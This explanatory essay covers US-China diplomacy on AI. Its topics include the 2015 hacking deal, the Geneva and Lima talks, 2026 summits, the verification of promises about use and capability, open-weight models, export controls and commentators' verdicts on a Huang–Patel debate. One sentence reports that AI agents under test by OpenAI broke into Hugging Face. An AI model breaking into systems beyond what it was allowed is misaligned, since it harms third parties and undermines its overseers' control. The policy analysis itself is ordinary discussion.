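Security firms disagreed at first about whether China kept its promise. CrowdStrike reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its customers, all technology or drug companies, in the three weeks after the agreement, starting the day after it was announced. FireEye looked at a longer period and found in June 2016 that successful break-ins by groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the decline had begun a year before the agreement, and FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and earlier American pressure. Some of the drop may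 also have come from hackers getting better at hiding.

The improvement didn't last. In November 2018, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was well outside the terms of the deal, though he accepted that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after it. A month later, American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies and tied them to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

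So Xi's promise about hacking probably did help for a year or two, even without inspections, which is better than Huang's critics usually acknowledge. But Xi made it under threat of sanctions, whereas Huang proposed talks as an alternative to treating China as an adversary.

### Geneva, Lima and the scientists

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024, for their first talks devoted to AI. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified for Anthropic in favour of chip controls, led the American side with a State Department official. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting.

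Six months later in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy promise, since neither government wanted to hand that decision to a machine. The two leaders didn't define human control or provide a way to check that it was kept. Mowshowitz still calls keeping AI out of nuclear command a clearly good first step.

Huang was wrong if he meant that scientists from the two countries weren't talking. Since October 2023, a group that includes the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao has held meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed several "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should be able to autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm.

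This is close to what Huang asked for two years later, but more precise. It limits what a model *can* do, however its owner promises to use it. It was not binding, though, and the first lab to come near the line was an American one, with Mythos Preview.

Scientists can do more than draft statements. In 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which countries could detect from abroad. It allowed underground tests because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. A research dialogue on AI could similarly find out which limits outsiders can check. This is the best argument for Huang's idea, but the treaty came five years after the Geneva meeting, and a Chinese lab probably matched Mythos Preview in six and a half months.

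### What the two governments did in 2026

A month after the interview, Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to promote the technology's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

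Others in China were more suspicious. Asia Times reported in July that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its export controls anyway, which it did in November.

The first session under Trump took place in New York in September. Some headlines wrongly called it the first ever. Economic officials held it as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats (Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*).

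Xi then came to Washington. According to the Chinese account of his talks with Trump, he proposed that the two countries continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). This is closer to Huang's proposal than anything else either government put forward in 2026. Like Huang, Xi didn't say which uses he meant.

The two governments took more modest steps, establishing a regular dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreeing to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety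 channel*. The two governments would probably struggle to define a banned use of the technology, since they couldn't settle on a name for it.

The incident channel could still be useful. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese bank instead, Beijing might have mistaken the breach for an American attack, and a quick message could have prevented retaliation. The channel is much less useful against deliberate attacks, because a government that orders one has no reason to report it.

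On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the countries to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report. Testing is work for specialists, so the dialogue could become the conversation between researchers that Huang wanted.

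Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must be involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account of the meeting includes only a general call from Xi to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). For now, the evidence for the military agreement is Bessent's statement. The agreement also wouldn't stop a human officer from ordering an AI model to attack a power grid.

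Trump showed little interest in detail. He rejected global AI regulation, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But he said he and Xi thought some guardrails would be good, at least at a minimal level. When a reporter asked what that level was, he said they hadn't got into definitions (B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report that cites Reuters).

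Seven months after the interview, the governments had talked more than Huang might have expected, but they had announced no limit on using AI to hack, and nothing they had agreed to could replace even a weak export control.

### Checking a promise about use

Mowshowitz supports talks with China, including talks between researchers, but calls Huang's answer on hacking hopelessly naive. He argues that China has a long history of carrying out cyberattacks after agreeing not to, and asks how anyone would verify a new promise once China had the models. He thinks China would, at a minimum, have to restrict and monitor every request users send to its models. He also thinks it is much easier to agree that AI shouldn't have an ability than to agree not to use an ability it already has.

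Three kinds of promise show where he is right:

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks with AI | Attacks that victims discover and trace | Flaws that a government finds and saves for later |
| No training runs above a certain size | Large data centres and their power supply | What the chips inside are doing |
| No publication of models above a certain level of hacking skill | Every published model, by testing it | Models that a lab or government keeps secret |

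The best reply to him on use is that nobody needs to watch every request, because attacks can be investigated from the victim's side. Security firms and intelligence agencies already trace attacks, and they measured China's behaviour after 2015 without inspecting anything in China. But they usually can't tell whether a person or a model found the flaw that an attack used, so a ban on hacking with AI would in practice be a ban on all hacking. The US and China have had a partial ban on hacking since 2015.

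A government that cares only about its own interests will keep such a promise if

p × L > G

where p is the chance that others trace a violation to it, L is what the penalty would cost it, and G is what it would gain. Suppose that an attack is worth $1 billion to the attacker and that investigators have a 30% chance of tracing it. The penalty then has to cost more than $3.3 billion. (These numbers are invented.) In 2015, the threat of sanctions supplied the L. In Huang's version L is close to zero, unless China values good relations with the United States enough to fear losing them. Models like Mythos Preview also raise G, because they make attacks cheaper and more likely to work.

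Limits on ability have their own problems. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 chips as fast as the H100, which would draw about 67 megawatts at the Horinger site's rate of power use. Satellite images can show a data centre of that size, but not whether it is training a model or running a video service, so the countries would have to let inspectors in. As algorithms improve, a lab could also reach the same ability with a smaller site.

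It may also be impossible to limit hacking skill alone. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came with better programming in general, and although Moonshot tried to reduce that skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model still matched Mythos 5. A treaty that kept models below that level might therefore have to limit their general programming ability too, and neither country has shown any sign of accepting that.

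Mowshowitz is right that a limit on what AI models can do is stronger, once in place, than a promise about how they will be used. But the promise is easier to get, because neither country has to give up a useful model.

### Models that anyone can download

Mowshowitz's third objection is that an agreement between two governments doesn't bind anyone else. Chinese labs publish their models' parameters, so people outside China can use them too. He writes that even if Beijing kept its own hackers in check and policed everyone in China, North Korea wouldn't care. He thinks agreements about use work only when very few actors have the ability, as with nuclear weapons.

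This became a practical problem in November, when Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. No agreement can now take that model away from criminals or North Korea.

But the objection is also a reason for the two countries to cooperate on the next such model, because Chinese banks and hospitals are targets too. In 1968, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to other countries. They didn't have to trust each other much, because each had its own reasons for wanting fewer nuclear powers.

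The equivalent for AI would be an agreement by labs in both countries to test a model's hacking skill before they publish its parameters, and to delay publication if it passes a certain level, so that companies have time to repair their software. This is the easiest of the three promises to check. The British and American testing institutes examined Kimi K3 together in July, and a Chinese institute could do the same with an American open-weight model. Moonshot has already accepted the aim by trying to reduce its model's hacking ability.

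But China would be giving up more than the United States, because its labs publish more of their best models. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is also using open models to win friends abroad. Huang would probably object too, because he thinks defenders need open models. A delay of a few months would partly address his concern, because defenders could have the model before everyone else.

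### Talking while the controls stay

Washington can hold talks with China and keep export controls at the same time. For more than forty years, the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In that time, Washington and Moscow signed the 1963 nuclear test ban, limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and a ban on one class of missiles in 1987.

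Export controls and talks also serve different purposes. Controls delay the day when a Chinese lab has a dangerous model, whether or not Beijing cooperates. Talks can reduce the harm after that day or keep an accident from becoming a crisis, and they become more important if the controls fail.

Some evidence supports Huang's suggestion that an adversarial attitude gets in the way of talks. At Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation spent part of a rare meeting complaining about American restrictions. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that the worsening relationship was hurting cooperation on AI risks. Beijing has also broken off security talks to punish Washington, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

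But the events of 2026 count against the stronger claim that controls prevent talks. Every step in the talks, from Beijing to Shenzhen, happened while the United States was still refusing to sell China its best chips. Washington cut off most large rentals of chips abroad days before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes Trump and Xi holding hands, hugging briefly and exchanging warm words. Xi used the meeting to ask for more coordination on AI safety. Bessent said that competition between the countries would not affect the military agreement.

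Friendly statements commit neither country to anything. Export controls could do more damage to talks if the countries tried to verify a limit on compute, because each side would have to declare how many chips it had and where. A Chinese lab that honestly declared smuggled chips would give American prosecutors evidence and put its suppliers out of business. Labs therefore have a reason to hide the chips that inspectors would need to count. Washington could promise not to act on declared chips, but that would reward the smugglers.

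### What Washington could trade

Controls also give the United States something to offer, but it has already traded some away for things other than AI safety. In July 2025, Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip in talks about China's exports of rare-earth magnets. That November, the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it, and China suspended new controls on rare earths. In December, Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China without announcing any Chinese commitment on AI in return.

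Offering more H200s might not gain the US much now. Bessent blames a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne, although Chinese companies didn't take delivery mainly because their government stopped them. Beijing would probably value high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more, since memory is the bottleneck in Huawei's production. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax its controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. HBM would also help Huawei replace Nvidia, so it is the concession that both Huang and the supporters of controls have most reason to oppose.

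Timing is another difficulty with such a trade. The United States would deliver chips at the start, while China would have to keep its promise for years. If Washington licensed 100,000 chips a quarter and discovered a violation after a year, China would still have the 400,000 chips.

Renting solves much of this problem, because the owner of the chips can cut off the customer. It also gives Washington something to offer, because the November rule on remote access requires licences for large rentals to Chinese companies. The government could grant these licences for a few months at a time for labs that let outsiders test their models before publication, and stop renewing them for labs that refuse. A lab that broke the agreement would soon lose its compute, a penalty that Huang's proposal lacked.

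Neither government has announced a plan of this kind. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where each will have to divide the concessions he is willing to make among AI, tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

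## How commentators judged the exchange

Few people who reviewed the interview in April were impressed by Huang's proposal for talks, and most of the best-known reviewers thought Patel had won the wider argument. Their reasons differed, and events later in the year strengthened some and weakened others.

### Why the exchange spread

Huang gives a lot of interviews, but interviewers rarely argue with him. ChinaTalk counts more than fifteen podcasts of an hour or longer since the export controls began in October 2022, almost none of which, it says, really raised chips or China. In its worst example, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense who now runs a national security think tank didn't ask Huang directly about the controls. The economist Alex Imas, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that Patel's question should have been the first one asked from the start.

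When Patel brought up Tesla and Apple, Huang took it as a prediction that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market too. His reply, "You're not talking to somebody who woke up a loser," was widely repeated. By April 17, according to Pirate Wires (2026), people had "endlessly (rightfully) memed" it. SemiAnalysis made a video combining the line with Huang's protest that "we are not a car" and footage of drifting sports cars. The hosts of the tech talk show TBPN played the video before they discussed anything else.

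The press mostly covered Huang's temper. Tom's Hardware wrote in its headline that he "nearly lost his composure", and Futurism wrote that he "blew his stack" over a question about national security. This is a little unfair, because Huang's famous line was about market share, and he said he was enjoying himself when Patel offered to change the subject.

Patel's own recap, about four minutes long, leaves out the line. In the version that TBPN played, Huang speaks well over half the words, including the last ones. The edit isn't hostile, but it omits Huang's comparison of CUDA with x86 and Arm. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford called that comparison Huang's strongest argument, though he thought Huang was wrong. Patel doesn't name a winner in the recap or say what he now thinks of the sales. Mowshowitz guesses that Patel mostly believed the case he was making, with some uncertainty.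 In *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, the investment analyst at MBI Deep Dives told readers to listen to the whole episode instead of the clips.

Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast page disagreed about who had spoiled the conversation. One called Huang "super evasive" and said he attacked whenever Patel cornered him. Another said Patel's arguments tend to go in circles, and suggested he should have restated Huang's position as a question, asking whether Huang thought the sales wouldn't speed up Chinese AI because China could make as many chips itself. Patel had asked almost exactly that. Both complaints are fair. Patel repeated himself largely because Huang kept answering a different question.

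A third listener parodied Huang's argument by applying it to military radar. In this version, if America doesn't sell China advanced radar, China will build its own, and American radar will no longer be the world's standard. Someone replied asking which side this was meant to support. The comparison holds only if chips are like military equipment, which Huang disputes.

### The verdicts for Patel

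Smith judged the exchange as a debate, mainly on how coherent each side's argument was. He was not neutral, having published a post called "America's chip export controls are working" in January. Still, he said Patel's case was coherent but not certain to be right, because it relied on many assumptions, and that Huang made some important points but expressed them badly.

Smith stopped finding Huang persuasive when Huang claimed that China already had enough compute. Smith admits that he isn't an AI researcher and can't judge whether many old chips can do the work of fewer new ones, so he tested the claim against Nvidia's profits and Huang's other statements. He also faults Huang for ignoring the controls on chipmaking equipment. Smith thinks people are still arguing about selling chips only because those controls have worked, presumably since China could make its own chips if it had the best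 tools.

ChinaTalk gives Patel the win "on substance and speaker points" but suspects that chip exports are a distraction. China's chip factories depend on foreign tools that Washington could restrict, and the Trump administration had done almost nothing to restrict them. ChinaTalk points instead to the MATCH Act, one of the two bills Amodei supports. The act would apply the equipment controls to all of China instead of particular companies, cover servicing of machines already installed there, and give allies a deadline to introduce similar rules.

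ChinaTalk also went through Huang's five layers and concluded that, among Western companies, only Nvidia and AMD gain commercially from selling AI chips to China. It found it surprising that more of the industry hadn't spoken up for limits, and mentioned fear that Nvidia would retaliate when allocating scarce chips. Huang told Patel that Nvidia fills orders first come, first served. Mowshowitz didn't believe him, because a real queue would have distributed chips very differently during the shortage. Neither ChinaTalk nor Mowshowitz has direct evidence of retaliation.

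In *Jensen vs. Dwarkesh on China Chips*, the security writer Daniel Miessler (2026) accepts that keeping China reliant on American technology would be good. But he thinks the best chips make China more dangerous "RIGHT NOW", and that Huang never addressed this. He thinks the worst moment was when Huang suggested that researchers from the two countries should sort the problem out, because he expects China to say anything to get an advantage. He thinks Huang overlooks the danger because of his "paycheck".

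Mowshowitz wrote the most detailed verdict, and one of the harshest. He thinks selling the chips to China would be a mistake while chips are scarce, even if AI were an ordinary technology, and that the case against the sales becomes overwhelming if superintelligence is coming. He owns Nvidia shares, which makes it hard to accuse him of bias against the company, though forgoing the sales would cost him little as a shareholder if he is right that Nvidia can sell every chip elsewhere.

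### The verdicts for Huang

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, had interviewed Huang a month before Patel did. According to ChinaTalk, he let Huang know how much he agreed with him about chip exports. Thompson had argued in 2025 that the United States is safer if China depends on chips made in Taiwan, because China would then lose its supply by attacking the island. He reasoned that if only America and its allies can buy those chips, a war that stopped production would hurt them far more than China.

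Neither Huang nor Patel discussed this argument, and one of TBPN's hosts wished they had. A reader of Mowshowitz's post guessed that Nvidia thinks along the same lines but that Huang couldn't say so in public. It is a better security argument for the sales than most of Huang's, since it works even if China is desperately short of compute. But it requires China to accept the dependence, and in 2026 Beijing kept out most of the H200s that Washington had licensed.

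The Internet Governance Project, Mueller's research group, also sided with Huang. It asked whether the controls are worth their cost and concluded that they are not, because they cause losses for American companies and a short lead has little military value. Of the reviewers on Huang's side, it relied most on published research.

A pseudonymous commentator called teortaxes, whom ChinaTalk quotes at length, defended Huang's judgement rather than his arguments. Teortaxes argued that Patel and the people who scored the interview are good at conversation, so they overrate consistency. In the commentator's view, someone who rose from cleaning toilets to running one of the world's most important companies probably knows which decisions lead to defeat, even if he explains them badly.

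This view has some merit, since executives often know more than they can put into a tidy argument. ChinaTalk adds that Huang had to speak with investors, Trump and the Chinese government all listening. But his record is much better evidence of what helps Nvidia win than of what helps the United States. Huang also told Patel that he had misjudged how much money Anthropic would need.

Mowshowitz thought the most serious defence he saw came from the podcaster Ed Elson, but that Elson's metaphors worked against Huang if you thought them through.

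### How soon AI will matter

Pirate Wires saw the argument as a clash between two philosophies of American foreign policy. TBPN's hosts said Patel thought Huang was selling something like nuclear weapons, while Huang thought he was selling computers. They traced the disagreement to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Patel expects AGI soon, but Huang doesn't seem to.

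Sriram Krishnan, whom Trump appointed as an adviser on AI, wrote that you could predict anyone's reaction to the podcast from whether they expected the leading labs to reach AGI in the next few years. He asked to hear from anyone who was an exception.

Smith and ChinaTalk both favoured Patel without relying on AGI, and ChinaTalk doubts that hacking deserves so much attention. teortaxes calls Huang a "Singularity Kingmaker" but still defends him. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, thinks Mythos alone shows that AI is strategically important enough to defeat Huang's case.

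A listener on Patel's site had a more useful version of Krishnan's idea. He thought Patel was right only if the next few years are critical, and that Huang was right if the contest will last for decades. Models improved quickly during the rest of 2026, which favours Patel. But fast progress also means that rivals soon reach any particular level, so a lead gained now may not last.

Mowshowitz thinks Huang's arguments are strong only for people who don't expect AGI, don't think it matters much who has the compute, and don't care whose models the world uses. He asks whether such people are betting against Nvidia's shares.

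### Chinese output and Nvidia's motives

Other commentators based their judgments on factual claims that later evidence can help check. Alec Stapp, co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, objected that Huang had answered a question about compute by citing China's share of the world's chips, when the relevant measure is FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output support his objection.

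Wildeford went further and called it "plainly false" that China had the capacity to train Mythos. He said the model had about 10 trillion parameters and that Anthropic trained it on Amazon's Trainium chips. TBPN's hosts had heard first that it was trained on Trainium, then on TPUs, then on Nvidia's Blackwell, and thought Anthropic had used a mixture. Kaplan's disclosure in December about the size of Anthropic's training runs makes Huang's claim look more plausible than Wildeford allowed. Wildeford would probably keep his verdict anyway, because he also argued that with more chips China could run far more hacking agents.

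Some commentators judged Huang by his motives. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, wrote that Huang "blatantly admits" he opposes the controls just to sell more chips. But Huang claimed throughout that the sales would help the United States, so he did not admit this. Mowshowitz thought reactions like Alperovitch's were about "one notch too harsh". In April, he was bothered less that Huang wanted to sell to everyone than that Huang kept misleading people to get permission.

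By November, Mowshowitz had become more critical of Huang. In *Jensen Huang Really Liked Selling China Advanced AI Chips*, Mowshowitz (2026) accuses Huang and Nvidia of having treated the American government as an adversary for years. His argument relies partly on an unproven claim about what Huang knew of smuggling.

Thompson's criticism that month is more telling because he had agreed with Huang. In *Obituaries*, published after Huang's resignation and a week before his return, Thompson (2026) argues that Nvidia followed the letter of the chip rules but never the spirit. His example is the A800, the version of the A100 with slower connections. Someone could share this complaint about the company's behavior and still think the sales were good policy. In *The fall of Jensen Huang*, Reece (2026) observes that people in technology were by then divided over Huang largely according to whom they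 followed online.

Patel's advantage among policy experts may partly reflect their profession. Ball thought Huang had mostly failed but regretted it, because he considers the field a "monoculture" in which young researchers struggle to be taken seriously unless they support export controls. Mowshowitz replied that a debate can also be one-sided because one side's arguments are bad, so the commentators' reasons are a better guide than the number who favored each side. The last column of the table is inferred from what each commentator wrote.

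| Commentator | Sided with | Main reason | What would most weaken the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Patel | Huang contradicted himself about China's compute | China making all the chips its labs want |
| Miessler | Patel | Better chips make China more dangerous now | China making equally good chips |
| ChinaTalk | Patel | Armed forces always have uses for more compute | Chinese factories managing without foreign tools |
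| Mowshowitz | Patel | Chips are scarce and superintelligence may be near | Plentiful chips and slow progress in AI, together |
| Thompson | Huang | China should depend on chips made in Taiwan | Beijing continuing to refuse the chips |
| Internet Governance Project | Huang | The controls cost more than a short lead is worth | A lead of a few months proving decisive |
| teortaxes | Huang | Huang's record of good decisions | Nvidia's interests diverging from the country's |

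If Huawei could supply everything Chinese labs wanted, Smith and Miessler would lose their main reason for siding with Patel, but Mowshowitz would still worry about superintelligence. If AI progress slowed sharply, Mowshowitz would be left with only his argument about the chip shortage, while Miessler's case would hardly change because he worries about what China can already do. Proof that Huang was arguing in good faith would embarrass Alperovitch and Miessler, but it wouldn't change how many chips China gets.
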